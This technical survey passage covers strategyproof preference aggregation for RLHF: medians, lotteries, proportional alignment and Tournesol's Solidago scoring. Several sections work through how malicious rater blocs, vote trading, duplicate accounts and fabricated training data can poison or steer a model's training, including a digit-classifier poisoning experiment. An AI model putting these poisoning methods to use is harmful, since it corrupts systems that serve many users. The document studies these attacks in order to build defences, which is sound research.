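| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

A thousand comparisons per rater may be enough to make lying barely worthwhile, but with 100 raters the estimation term falls to 0.1 only when each makes ten million comparisons, or a billion in total. The preference datasets in the poisoning experiments held at most about 161,000 comparisons. Increasing the number of raters from 100 to 1,000 lowers the first term from about 0.32 to 0.1, but each rater would then have to make a billion comparisons to keep the estimation term at 0.1.

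The actual loss may be far smaller than this limit. The factor k appears because the proof adds up all the raters' estimation errors, but the median can't move by more than the largest individual error. If every rater's weight on a feature is off by at most 0.01, the median is also off by at most 0.01, whether there are ten raters or a thousand.

The constants, however, can be large. They include the factor 2 + e^M + e^{−M}, where M is the largest reward the method allows. This factor rises from about 5 when M is 1 to about 150 when M is 5, and offsetting that increase takes nearly 900 times as many comparisons. Raters with strong preferences choose the same way almost every time, so it is hard to tell from their choices exactly how strong those preferences are.

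The support for the method is mathematical, and the abstract of the published paper mentions no experiments.

### A mild majority outvotes an intense minority

Suppose 60% of raters value a feature at +1 and 40% value it at −3. The median is +1, so the policy sets the feature to its maximum of 1. The average weight is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the best policy would set it to −1. Social welfare is −0.6 under the median policy and +0.6 under the best one, and even leaving the feature at zero would be better than following the median. Adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't change the result.

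This contradicts the welfare guarantee, under which the loss should vanish as raters and comparisons increase. The abstract by Kleine Buening and colleagues also promises convergence to the optimal policy, and the only condition it mentions is coverage. The proof relies on a lemma about the population of raters. If their weights are independent draws from a distribution with thin tails, the lemma limits the chance that the median and average differ by t or more to

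$$2 \exp\left( -\frac{c\,k\,t^2}{d\,\sigma^2} \right)$$

where σ measures the spread of the weights and c is a constant. The 60–40 population meets the lemma's condition, because any distribution with bounded weights has thin tails. Yet among 1,000 raters drawn from it, the chance that fewer than half value the feature at +1 is below one in a hundred million. The median is therefore almost certainly +1, while the average stays close to −0.6. The lemma predicts that a gap this large becomes ever less likely as k grows, but in this case it becomes ever more likely.

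The error is in a step that assumes well under half of the raters exceed the population average by at least t. That is true for a bell curve when t is large enough, but in the 60–40 population, 60% of raters exceed the average by 1.6. Adding raters brings the sample median closer to the population median, which may be far from the average.

The method converges to the best policy only if the population's median and average have the same sign on every feature that affects welfare. Symmetric populations satisfy this because their median and average are equal. But even for them the median isn't necessarily the best choice, since *Truthful Univariate Estimators* shows that other strategyproof methods estimate a symmetric population's average more accurately.

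How often the signs differ depends on whether raters want opposite things or just care by different amounts. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared four datasets and found that people judging kidney allocation and food donations differed mostly in how much they cared. The median would seldom have the wrong sign there, because it has the same sign as the average when nearly everyone leans the same way. On trolley problems and chatbot responses, people more often wanted opposite things.

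A minority can lose even when nobody opposes it. Suppose ten raters in a hundred use screen readers and value plain formatting at +3, while the other ninety don't care. The median weight is zero, so the method gives plain formatting no reward, although it would help ten people and harm no one. If the ninety slightly prefer decorative formatting, with a weight of −0.01 on plain formatting, the method will choose decorative formatting once it has enough data. Compared with neutral formatting, that is a total gain of 0.9 for the ninety and a total loss of 30 for the ten.

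Exaggeration can increase the damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that raters who overstate their weights without changing the signs can't make the policy worse, because the overstatement only guards against estimation errors. That holds if the median and average agree. But in the 60–40 case with little data, the cautious policy might leave the feature at zero, and exaggeration by the majority could push it to +1, which lowers social welfare from zero to −0.6.

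### What a bloc of ten can do

In the fixed case, ninety raters want a feature at its maximum and ten want it at its minimum. The median matches the preference of the ninety. The ten get nothing whether or not they exaggerate, so they do worse than under the pooled model with β at 1, which gave them a tenth of the answers. A malicious bloc that wants the model to insult its users also gets nothing if the other ninety raters object. One person with duplicate accounts would need 91 of them to outvote ninety honest raters, whereas under the max-min method they only needed enough to form one cluster.

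The bloc has much more power over close votes. If the other ninety split 49 to 41, the ten decide the outcome. A bloc with a sincere preference can do this without lying, but a malicious bloc can choose whichever side does more harm. Suppose 49 raters value a feature at +3 and 41 value it at −1. Without the bloc, the ninety would get the feature at its maximum, with an average utility of about 1.18. If the bloc joins the 41, the feature is set to its minimum and the ninety's average utility falls to about −1.18.

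Features that most people ignore are also vulnerable. If ninety raters don't care about a feature, noise gives about half of them a positive estimated weight and half a negative one. If ten other raters vote together, a plain median would then take the sign they chose about 83% of the time. The confidence sets prevent this, because the ninety estimates are all compatible with zero and the cautious policy leaves the feature alone. The same caution also blocks ten honest raters who care about the feature, such as people who use screen readers.

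Blocs can also gain by trading votes. Suppose 46 raters want formality and 54 oppose it, and humour has the same split. Five of the opponents of formality mildly dislike it (−1) but badly want humour (+3), and five of the opponents of humour feel the reverse. If everyone votes honestly, both features end up at their minimum and each of the ten gets a utility of −2. If each group votes for the feature the other wants, both features win by 51 to 49 and each of the ten gets a utility of +2. No single rater could have gained by lying, and Moulin's guarantee for groups doesn't extend to several features. The deal is fragile, though, because each member would do better by secretly voting honestly on the feature they dislike.

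### The geometric median is not strategyproof

The feature-by-feature median depends on how the developer defines the features. A geometric median avoids this by treating each rater's weights as a point in space and choosing the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. On a line, this is the ordinary median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare the geometric median to a tug-of-war in which every rater pulls the result towards their own point with the same force, however far away that point is.

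A minority of raters can't move the geometric median arbitrarily far, even if they collude, which is one reason researchers use it to defend against poisoned data. But an honest minority gains little from switching to the median. If 60 of 100 raters have identical weights, the median equals those weights, because the other 40 are too few to move it.

However, a single rater can gain by lying. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that each rater wants the result to be as close as possible to their own point. Their simplest example has three raters, one so far to the right that its pull always points right. Three equal pulls cancel out only when they are 120 degrees apart, so if one of the other two raters changes their report, the result moves along a fixed line. If that rater is honest, the result stops where the direction to their point makes a 60-degree angle with the line, which is about 1.15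 times as far from their point as the closest point on the line. By misreporting, they can move the result to that closest point.

They also prove that no limit on this factor holds for every arrangement of raters. The largest gains require the dishonest rater's true point to lie in a very precise position, so they are unlikely in practice. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle. A rater often does best by reporting weights closer to the dimension on which the others are most divided. If many raters do this, the reports become more concentrated on that dimension, which strengthens the incentive. Eventually the vote may ignore every other dimension.

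The factor does have a limit in large populations. If the other raters' points are drawn independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, then with enough raters the factor is very likely to stay below a value that depends on the distribution. The limit is weaker for a rater who cares most about the dimensions that divide people most. To counter this, the developer can rescale the space before taking the geometric median and reverse the rescaling afterward. This weakens the pull along divisive dimensions and strengthens it along the others.

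### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the problem of dependent features by holding a separate vote on each query, which is again a choice between two responses. The developer uses each rater's reward model to work out which response the rater would choose, and a rule fixed in advance turns these votes into a probability for each response. The rule may differ between queries, but an extra vote for a response must never lower that response's probability, and a unanimous vote must always decide the query.

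They prove that every such method is strategyproof. A false report can only turn some of a rater's votes against the responses that rater prefers, and exaggeration changes no votes. The result holds however the features of the two responses depend on each other, because the choice on one query doesn't restrict the choice on another. The proof assumes that the developer knows each rater's reported weights exactly, so noisy choices would again leave a small incentive to exaggerate. It also covers only choices between two responses.

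Majority voting on each query neglects intense minorities just as the median does, and it is open to the same vote trading. But the developer can also choose rules that favour a minority. Suppose each query is a choice between answering a question and refusing to answer it, and ten raters disagree with the other ninety. The ten get their way this often:

| Rule | Ten vote to refuse | Ten vote to answer |
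|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 0% | 0% |
| Follow a randomly drawn rater | 10% | 10% |
| Refuse if at least ten raters vote to refuse | 100% | 0% |

All three rules are strategyproof. Adding Moulin's fictitious raters can turn the median into the third rule. If the developer adds 81 fictitious raters who always vote to refuse, ten real votes to refuse bring the total to 91 out of 181, a majority.

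The threshold protects ten people who recognise a danger that the other ninety miss, but it is based only on the number of people on each side, not on how much they care. A malicious bloc of ten could make the model refuse every question, but it couldn't make the model give a harmful answer that the other ninety had voted to refuse.

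## Proportional rules: giving each group its share of the outcome

If ten raters disagree with ninety, a proportional rule gives the ten a tenth of the answers. The median gives them none, and the max-min method gives them half or more. The simplest proportional rule is a lottery that no single rater can manipulate, but it loses welfare when some raters care much more than others. The lottery also depends on an accurate count of the raters, because every extra account adds to its owner's share.

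### Drawing one rater and following their choice

Voting theorists call this lottery random dictatorship. For each answer, the system picks one rater uniformly at random and produces the response that rater likes best.

A pooled model resembles a lottery among raters, and lying can't help in either for the same reason. A report counts only when the lottery draws the rater who made it, and honesty then gets that rater's favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe strategyproof methods in general as menus. The other raters' reports determine which outcomes are available to a rater, and the method picks the one this rater likes best. In a lottery among 100 raters, each rater's menu is a free choice over 1% of the answers. Exaggerating a preference or ranking a rival last doesn't enlarge the menu.

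If ten of 100 raters form a bloc that wants response B, they get it whenever the lottery draws one of them, which is 10% of the time. Coordination can't raise that figure, because the bloc's reports don't affect what happens when the lottery draws one of the other ninety raters. Raters with different favourites can still gain by agreeing on a compromise. Suppose two raters each value their own favourite at 1, the other's at 0, and a third response at 0.9. If both name the third response, each gets an expected value of 0.018 from the two raters' draws, compared with 0.01 if each names their own favourite. This changes only the 2% of answers that the two raters already controlled.

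The limit on strategyproof RLHF methods described earlier comes from a theorem on voting lotteries in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977). The theorem implies that if raters may hold any preferences over three or more responses, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof lottery that never picks a response when everyone prefers the same alternative to it. Systems that choose between two responses at a time have more options, including taking a majority vote on each query, as discussed under the median.

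A developer can also give groups proportional shares without choosing at random. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a developer who selects one response per prompt as a training target. Half the annotators always prefer the most concise response, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. Picking the most popular response would favour the concise one every time, whereas a proportional sequence of 60 prompts would favour the three groups 30, 20 and 10 times. Unlike the lottery, a rule that balances later decisions against earlier ones has to track who has already got what they wanted, so raters can gain by pretending to dislike a response that would have won anyway.

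### Turning the lottery into one model

A developer could train a separate model for each rater and draw one of them for every query. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can give every rater the same expected welfare. Their method summarises a model by its impact:

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[ \alpha_z \left( \sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right) \right]$$

Here z is a query with two possible responses, α_z is the difference between the responses' features, θ is the model's weights, and σ is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. The impact lists how much more of each feature the model delivers than choosing between the responses at random would. A rater's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the rater's own weight for that feature, so each rater's welfare is the same under any two systems with the same impact.

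To build the model, the developer calculates, for each rater, the impact of always choosing the response that rater prefers, then averages these impacts and looks for the weights that produce the average. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exactly one set of weights does so, unless the average lies at the edge of what is possible, for example because all raters agree on everything. In that case, a model can come as close to the average as the developer likes. The calculation uses only the side each rater takes on each query, so the exaggeration that benefits a rater under ordinary pooling has no effect once the developer knows each rater's preferences.

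The single model produces the same welfare as the lottery but may give different answers. Suppose ninety raters want more of some feature and ten want less. In half the queries the responses differ by 1 on that feature, and in the other half by 2. The lottery gives the ten their preferred response on 10% of both kinds of query. The single model does so on about 19% of the queries with small differences and 5% of those with large ones. Compared with the lottery, the ten gain as much on the small differences as they lose on the large ones. A developer who had promised them a tenth of the answers on every topic would have to run the lottery itself.

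### What the lottery loses when some raters care more

Suppose ninety raters prefer A by 1 and ten prefer B by 100. Relative to a coin toss, always choosing B gives an average welfare of 4.55. The lottery chooses B only 10% of the time, so its average welfare is −3.64.

The developer could give the ten more tickets in the lottery, but would have to do so before seeing any reports. Otherwise raters would exaggerate to win tickets. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any fixed allocation of tickets there is a population for which the lottery achieves as small a fraction of the best possible welfare as one cares to name. The following preferences, over two equally common queries, show how this can happen:

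| | Preference for A over B | Preference for D over E |
|---|---|---|
| Each of ten raters | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Each of ninety raters | −1 | −1 |
| Average of all 100 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The best policy chooses A and E, but the lottery never draws a rater who would choose both, because each of the ten would choose A and D and each of the ninety would choose B and E. However many tickets the ten have, the lottery produces A exactly as often as D, and the two averages cancel to zero. Very little welfare is at stake here because the two sides' strong preferences almost balance, but the loss is large in the example with only A and B.

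On real choices, a lottery with equal tickets lost between a sixth and two-fifths of the best achievable gain over a coin toss:

| Choices about | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

Measuring these losses against the coin-toss baseline makes them look larger than they would on other scales. In the fixed case, the lottery loses 20% by this measure, but 9% with the utilities of 1 and 0 used earlier.

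If all raters cared equally and every query had the same split, the loss would be 100% minus the gap, or 34% for kidneys and 59% for trolley problems. The measured losses are smaller, likely in part because the lottery does worst on close queries, where the raters as a whole have little to lose. The trolley figure is the least reliable, because the estimated preferences predicted only about 60% of the choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues held back for testing. Errors of that size make people look more divided than they are. The food donation data came from only 19 people.

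The lottery spread welfare more evenly than either the pooled model or the policy with the highest average welfare, but it left some of the chatbot annotators worse off than a coin toss would have.

### Inferring group shares from pooled comparisons

To produce a drawn rater's favourite response, a developer needs to know who gave which label. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* introduces a method, population-proportional alignment, that needs only the pooled comparisons. It treats all raters with the same favourite response as a group and works out how large each group could be. For each response, it finds the worst result against any rival:

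$$u_i = \min_{y \neq y_i} P(y_i \succ y)$$

where P is the share of raters who prefer one response to the other. Raters whose favourite is y_i prefer it to every rival, so their share of the population, w_i, can't exceed u_i. If a response loses to some rival by 70 to 30, for example, it can be the favourite of at most 30% of raters. The policy then produces each response in proportion to this limit:

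$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

With only two responses, the limits equal the true shares, so ninety raters who want A and ten who want B get exactly 90% and 10%. With three or more, the data may fit several populations. In one population, a third of the raters rank the responses ABC, a third BAC and a third CAB. In another, two-thirds rank them ABC and one-third CBA. In both, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one.

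| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with this favourite, three-way population | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share with this favourite, two-way population | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Limit u | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Policy | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Whichever population is the real one, every group gets at least 75% of its share. The paper calls this kind of guarantee proportional alignment, meaning that each response's probability is at least α times the share of raters who like it best. For this method, α is at least one divided by the sum of the limits, and a developer can calculate that bound from the data. The guarantee can be weak when raters disagree a lot. If raters split 50 to 50 on every pair of responses, the data don't favour any response, yet half the raters could like the same one best. So with M responses, no method that uses only pooled comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of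 its share, which is 10% when there are 20 responses.

### Why pooled data reproduce one lottery but not the other

The paper proves that no method can recover random dictatorship from pooled comparisons. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found that ordinary pooled training already behaves like a randomly drawn rater. Both results are correct because the drawn rater chooses from a different set of responses in each.

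In the result by Wojtowicz and colleagues, a randomly drawn rater chooses between two responses. In both populations above, that rater picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and the pooled data record this rate. A program that allocates kidneys between two patients can therefore approximate the lottery without knowing who gave which label. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, the rater picks a favourite from all the responses. That lottery would produce B a third of the time in one population and never in the other, but the pooled data don't show which population the raters come from. The developer of a chatbot, which can give many different answers, therefore needs records of who gave which label.

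Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) accept this limit in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They train a small set of reward models so that, for each pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score one response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The system can then pick a model at random for each request, much as random dictatorship picks a rater. They note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can fit the same pooled data, so the models need not correspond to real groups. In the example, three models that copied the three-way population would fit the data perfectly, and so would two that copied the two-way population, but only the set of three would ever produce B.

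### How much a lying group can gain

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* also introduces population-bounded manipulability, a property that limits how often a group can get its favourite response by lying, based on the group's share w. For population-proportional alignment, the limit is (w + 1)/2, or 55% for a group of ten in a hundred. The proof assumes that everyone else is honest and that the group cares only about how often its favourite appears.

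Such a group still does best by ranking k first, since this raises u_k as far as the group can without raising any rival's limit. Lying can therefore help only by lowering the rivals' limits. But the honest supporters of each rival always prefer it, so its limit can't fall below their share. Together the rivals' limits add up to at least 1 − w, which gives

$$\pi(k) \;\leq\; \frac{u_k}{u_k + 1 - w} \;\leq\; \frac{w+1}{2}$$

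The bloc can never quite reach 55%. Since u_k is at most 1, the middle expression is at most 1/(2 − w), or 52.6% for a bloc of ten. It also shows that the bloc's power depends on how other raters view its favourite:

| Worst result of the bloc's favourite against any rival | Most that a bloc of ten can get |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 22% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 90% | 50% |

If the other ninety raters all prefer the same rival to the bloc's favourite response, the bloc can't get more than its 10%. It can approach half only if most of the other raters like its favourite too.

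A bloc can come fairly close to the bound in an extreme case. Suppose each of the other ninety raters has a different favourite, and there are two other responses, C and D. Of the ninety, 79 rank C second and D third, while 11 rank D second and C last. They order the remaining responses in varied ways. The bloc likes C best and D least. If everyone is honest, each of the ninety favourites has a limit of 11%, and C gets 8% of the answers. If the bloc instead claims to rank D second, each favourite loses to D by 99 to 1, so its limit falls to 1% and C's share rises to 47%.

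The lie raises the bloc's share of the answers almost sixfold, but C was also the second choice of 79 other raters, who may well be glad to see more of it. The 11 raters who ranked C last lose the most. The scenario also requires 92 responses and a bloc that knows which rival to promote.

A small group can get far more than its share without lying. Suppose 45 raters rank the responses A, C, B, another 45 rank them B, C, A, and the other ten like C best. The limits are 45% for A, 45% for B and 55% for C, so C gets 38% of the answers. The ten benefit because everyone else ranks C second. They can't raise C's share further by lying, since the limits for A and B already equal their true shares.

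### Results on films and language models

The paper tests the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF recommended films that beat a randomly chosen one 77.8% of the time, but it gave some groups nothing. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other policy beats head to head, scored 77.1% and also gave some groups nothing. Population-proportional alignment scored 59.9%, but its worst-served group got 49% of its proportional share. A group making up a tenth of the viewers could be sure of only about 5% of the recommendations.

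A developer can give up some proportionality to favour popular responses by multiplying each response's limit u by e^{su} before rescaling. A higher s favours responses that do well against all their rivals. With s at 1, groups gained an average of 0.09 percentage points by lying, compared with 6.1 for standard RLHF and 1.2 for NLHF. These averages don't rule out a much larger gain for one group. The adjustment also reduces minorities' shares. In the fixed case, setting s to 1 cuts the ten raters' share from 10% to 4.8%, and setting it to 10 cuts it to less than 0.01%.

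The results for a language model with three billion parameters were less proportional. In one test, 1,000 simulated raters ranked ten colours. The worst-served group got 9% of its share, compared with essentially nothing under DPO, while the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. In another, GPT-4.1 wrote answers for two groups with 80% and 20% of the population:

| Groups | Method | Win rate against original model | Share received by worst-served group |
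|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolchild or PhD student | Proportional | 76.1% | 14% |
| Schoolchild or PhD student | DPO | 77.0% | 13% |
| Friendly or unfriendly | Proportional | 84.0% | 50% |
| Friendly or unfriendly | DPO | 84.8% | 38% |

In theory, both groups should get their full share when there are only two, so the trained models fell well short. Training included a penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have lowered the shares. The researchers say that using GPT-4.1 to judge which group each answer suited added noise and obscured the trade-off between win rate and proportionality. They used only the film data to measure the gain from lying, so the bound has not been tested on a trained language model.

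### Duplicate accounts and the fight over who counts

Both methods take the number of raters as given, so each extra account a person opens increases that person's share of the lottery. Against ninety honest raters, one person gets 1.1% of the lottery with a single account, 10% with ten accounts, and half with ninety. By contrast, duplicate accounts have no effect under the median until there are enough to change the majority, and extra accounts in the same cluster have no effect under the max-min method.

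Voting theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can benefit from voting more than once. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) cites a proof that the strong version, which also covers casting several different votes, implies strategyproofness. The reverse isn't true, since random dictatorship is strategyproof but not false-name-proof in this strong sense.

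Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* identifies the rules that are false-name-proof, never leave voters worse off for voting, and treat all options alike. Such a rule sometimes picks an option completely at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if they disagree. Duplicate votes are useless because a single dissenting vote already has the maximum effect, but this also gives a lone malicious rater a lot of influence. Suppose the options are A, B and a harmful response C that everyone except one rater ranks last. That rater forces a coin toss whenever C is one of the two options drawn, so the rule produces C a third of the time, compared with 1% under the lottery.

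A better remedy is to make extra accounts expensive. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) show that when each additional vote has a cost, a rule for two options can discourage duplicates and still almost always choose the majority's option in a large population. Charging for extra accounts also protects the lottery. Among a million honest raters, an extra account adds less than one-millionth to its owner's share. Someone who would pay $1 million to control every answer would gain less than $1 from each extra account, so even a cheap identity check could make duplicates unprofitable. The same check would do little to deter duplicates in a pool of a hundred raters. Duplicate accounts may even earn money if the developer pays raters for their labels.

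*Safe Voting* (2020) notes that research on duplicate-proof voting has mainly produced impossibility results, and mentions identifying and removing fake accounts as a related task. But removing fake accounts doesn't settle which real people should be counted. A campaign could bring ninety real supporters to an open rating platform and gain half the probability in the lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF already has this problem, because the weights depend on who enters the labelling pool.

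A developer could instead assign tickets to groups in proportion to their share of the public. Suppose a minority with ten honest raters has 10% of the tickets, and an attacker adds ninety accounts that claim to belong to it. The attacker gets 9% of the answers instead of nearly half. But the ten honest members are left with 1%, so they lose most of their influence while the other groups keep theirs.

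### Malicious raters get their share too

If ten of a hundred raters want a harmful response C on every query, the lottery produces C 10% of the time. A chatbot that gives a million answers a day would then give 100,000 harmful ones, and even a single malicious rater would cause 10,000. Population-proportional alignment also allows these ten raters to get C up to 10% of the time, even if everyone else ranks it last. Pooling with a small β or using the median would almost never produce C.

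Halpern and colleagues offer a possible defence by proving that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with the population far more than necessary, with a limited loss of accuracy. In the fixed case, a model that always sides with the ninety disagrees with a randomly chosen rater 10% of the time, and one that always sides with the bloc disagrees 90% of the time. A developer who removed every model with more than eight times the lowest achievable disagreement would remove the bloc's. But the same rule would also remove the model of an honest minority of ten that disagreed just as often.

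The developer could instead use different rules for different queries. The strategyproofness proof by Wojtowicz and colleagues still holds if the developer chooses the rules before seeing any reports. A lottery could settle questions of tone or length, where giving ten raters a tenth of the answers does little harm, and a majority vote or a low threshold for refusal could settle dangerous requests. Raters couldn't gain by lying about either kind of query, but they would have a strong interest in how the developer sorted the queries. A minority could lose its share on any topic the developer classified as dangerous.

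## Tournesol: a personal model for each rater and a cap on each rater's effect

A proportional rule needs an accurate count of the raters, which is hard to get when anyone can open an account. Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos, has this problem. It fits a separate model to each contributor, as the averaging and median methods do, but it also caps how far each contributor can move a video's score. The cap keeps a small bloc from controlling the result, but it also limits the influence of ten honest people when nobody else has an opinion.

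Tournesol is a participatory research project on the ethics of recommendation algorithms. Volunteers choose two videos and report which one they would recommend more widely. They can also compare the two on criteria such as "clear and pedagogical" (VentureBeat, *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*). *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 10,000 active users had scored more than 35,000 videos with more than 190,000 comparisons. The project was still recruiting volunteers in 2026 and updated its browser extension that May. More recent research on such scoring methods, *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), combines comparisons with direct ratings.

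Like a reward model, Tournesol turns comparisons into scores, though it uses the scores to rank videos rather than to train a chatbot. It relies on raters whom nobody has hired or vetted.

### From a comparison to a global score

Since September 2023, Tournesol has calculated its scores with a system called Solidago. Contributors answer each comparison with a number from −10 to 10, which shows which video they prefer and how strongly. Solidago fits a score to every video a contributor has compared, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to graded answers. If s is the answer divided by 10 and d is the difference between the two videos' scores, each comparison adds

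$$\ln\frac{\sinh d}{d} - s\,d$$

to the total that Solidago minimises, along with a small penalty on extreme scores. A contributor who makes a single comparison and answers 5 gets a difference of about 1.7 between the two videos. Answering 10 makes it 10. Exaggeration is therefore easy at this stage, and the later stages have to contain it.

Solidago also gives each contributor a trust score between 0 and 1. Contributors get full trust if they confirm an email address at a domain where it is hard to create many accounts, such as that of the World Health Organization. An address from a free provider gives no trust, but contributors can vouch for one another. Someone who vouches for n people passes on 0.8/(5 + n) of their own trust to each. If a person's only voucher is fully trusted and vouches for nobody else, that person gets a score of about 0.13.

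Trust then determines each contributor's voting weight, separately for each video. Tournesol's users wanted contributors without trust to have some influence, so Solidago raises low weights to a common minimum. It sets this minimum so that the total weight added to a video never exceeds 2 plus a tenth of its raters' combined trust. Contributors can keep a rating private, but it then counts half as much as a public one because outsiders can't audit it.

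Contributors' scores aren't directly comparable, since one person may have judged only excellent videos and another only poor ones. Solidago selects the 100 contributors who have compared the most videos, among those with a trust of at least 0.1. It then puts everyone on the same scale, using the videos that both these 100 and other contributors have compared.

A video's global score is roughly the 20th percentile of its raters' scores, weighted by voting weight. A video that everyone finds good therefore scores higher than one that half the raters love and half hate. Solidago then converts the result x into a displayed score between −100 and 100 with the formula 100x/√(1 + x²). A video that nobody has rated scores 0.

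### How a personal model gives a liar leverage

Personal models look like a safeguard, because each one depends mainly on its owner's data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, show that this independence also helps attackers. ("Byzantine" describes participants who may behave in any way at all.) They study systems that tie each rater's personal model θ_n to a shared model ρ by minimising

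$$\sum_{n} \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_{n} \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2$$

The first sum measures how badly the personal models fit their owners' data D_n, and the second penalises the personal models' distance from the shared model. When the training is federated, each participant sends the server a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to move the shared model. Researchers had long studied attackers who send false gradients, but critics considered such attacks unrealistic when trusted machines compute the gradients.

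Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that false data can do the same harm. If the training problem is convex, with no misleading local optima, a rater can use false data to bring the shared model as close as they like to any target that a steady stream of false gradients could reach. The proof relies on the property that anyone who supplies enough data gets a personal model close to their true preferences, whatever the others do. An honest minority would want this property, but a dishonest rater can use it to put their own personal model wherever they want, and that model then pulls on the shared model just as a false gradient would.

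With the squared penalty and plenty of data from every rater, the shared model is the average of the personal models. If ten honest raters have models at 0, an attacker can move the shared model to 1 by supplying data that put their own model at 11.

The 2022 experiments used small models. In one, ten honest users each had 6,000 images of handwritten digits, and an attacker wanted a simple classifier to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attacker succeeded completely with 2,000 fabricated images, equal to 3.3% of the honest users' data. The fabricated images had pixel values that no real image could have. An attack with valid pixel values worked equally well but needed many more images.

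The squared penalty causes this weakness because it makes a personal model pull harder the further away it is. When the researchers penalised plain distance instead, every model pulled with the same limited force, as in the geometric median, and the attack with false gradients failed. In *Strategyproof Learning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) used this principle to build Licchavi, a system that caps each rater's pull on each feature and weakens the pull of raters with little data. They prove that a rater with plenty of data can't gain by lying if the data determine each feature separately. Otherwise, they offer only an approximate guarantee for large populations.

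### Honest disagreement gives attackers cover

Limiting each rater's pull doesn't solve the whole problem. Farhadkhani and colleagues use their equivalence result to extend an older impossibility theorem from false gradients to false data. Suppose F of N raters are malicious, and a method's error is the distance between its shared model and the average of the honest raters' true models. No method can guarantee an error smaller than

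$$\frac{F}{N-F} \times \text{the largest distance between two honest raters}$$

and if half or more of the raters are malicious, no guarantee of this kind is possible.

The fixed case shows why the limit exists. Suppose ninety raters report a model at 0 and ten report a model at 1. If the ten are lying, all the honest raters agree, so a method with such a guarantee must return 0. But if the ten are honest and ten of the other ninety are lying, the honest average is 10/90, or about 0.11. The reports are identical in both cases, so the method still returns 0. Its error is then a ninth of the distance between the two honest groups, and it grows in proportion to that distance.

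In the second case, the honest minority has no influence, because the method has to allow for the possibility that its members are lying.

### A spring that holds the score near zero

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, don't try to recognise false reports. They limit how much any report can matter, through a property they call Lipschitz resilience. A voting method is L-Lipschitz resilient if removing one voter's reports θ_n never changes any alternative's score by more than L:

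$$\left| \mathrm{Vote}_a(\theta) - \mathrm{Vote}_a(\theta_{-n}) \right| \leq L$$

A group of F malicious voters can then move a score by at most F × L.

Neither the average nor the ordinary median has this property. On a platform with thousands of videos, many have only one or two raters, and a video's only rater decides both its average and its median. Allouah and colleagues therefore use a quadratically regularised median:

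$$\arg\min_{z} \; \frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_{n} |z - \theta_n|$$

The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the score z back towards zero with a force of z/L. Each voter pulls with a force of at most 1, so one voter can move the score by at most L. With L at 0.1, a lone voter who reports 5 moves the score from 0 to 0.1. Ten such voters move it to 1, and 50 are needed to move it to 5.

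This is another case of Moulin's median with fictitious raters. With N real raters, the spring has the same effect as adding N + 1 fictitious raters whose reports are evenly spaced from −NL to NL. A rater who cares about only one video, and wants its score as close as possible to their own, therefore can't gain by exaggerating. This argument doesn't cover the rescaling stage, where a false score for one video can affect how a rater's other scores count. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether the full method is strategyproof.

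### How far ten raters can move a score

Tournesol sets L at 0.1 and makes one change to this median. Raters who score a video below its current global score pull it down with full force, while those who score it higher pull it up with only a quarter of that force. (The formula printed in *Solidago* has these two forces the wrong way round, but the text and proofs fit this version.) A bloc can therefore bury a video much more easily than it can promote one. For a video that nobody else has rated, the limits are:

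| Bloc | Total voting weight | Highest displayed score | Lowest displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten untrusted accounts | 2 | 5 | −20 |
| A thousand untrusted accounts | 2 | 5 | −20 |
| Ten fully trusted contributors | 10 | 24 | −71 |
| The same ten with unlimited fake accounts | up to 57 | 82 | −98 |

These figures assume that the bloc gives extreme scores with little uncertainty, and they ignore any further effect through rescaling.

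The last row is higher because the cap applies to voting weight, which trusted people can pass on. Hoang and colleagues prove that one contributor's vouches can add at most four times that contributor's own trust to the network, however many fake accounts vouch for further fake accounts. Ten trusted attackers could create up to 40 units of trust in addition to their own 10, and the allowance for untrusted accounts would add another 7. Getting close to the 40 units would take a huge number of accounts. If each attacker vouched directly for 100 fake accounts, the ten would create only about 7.6 units.

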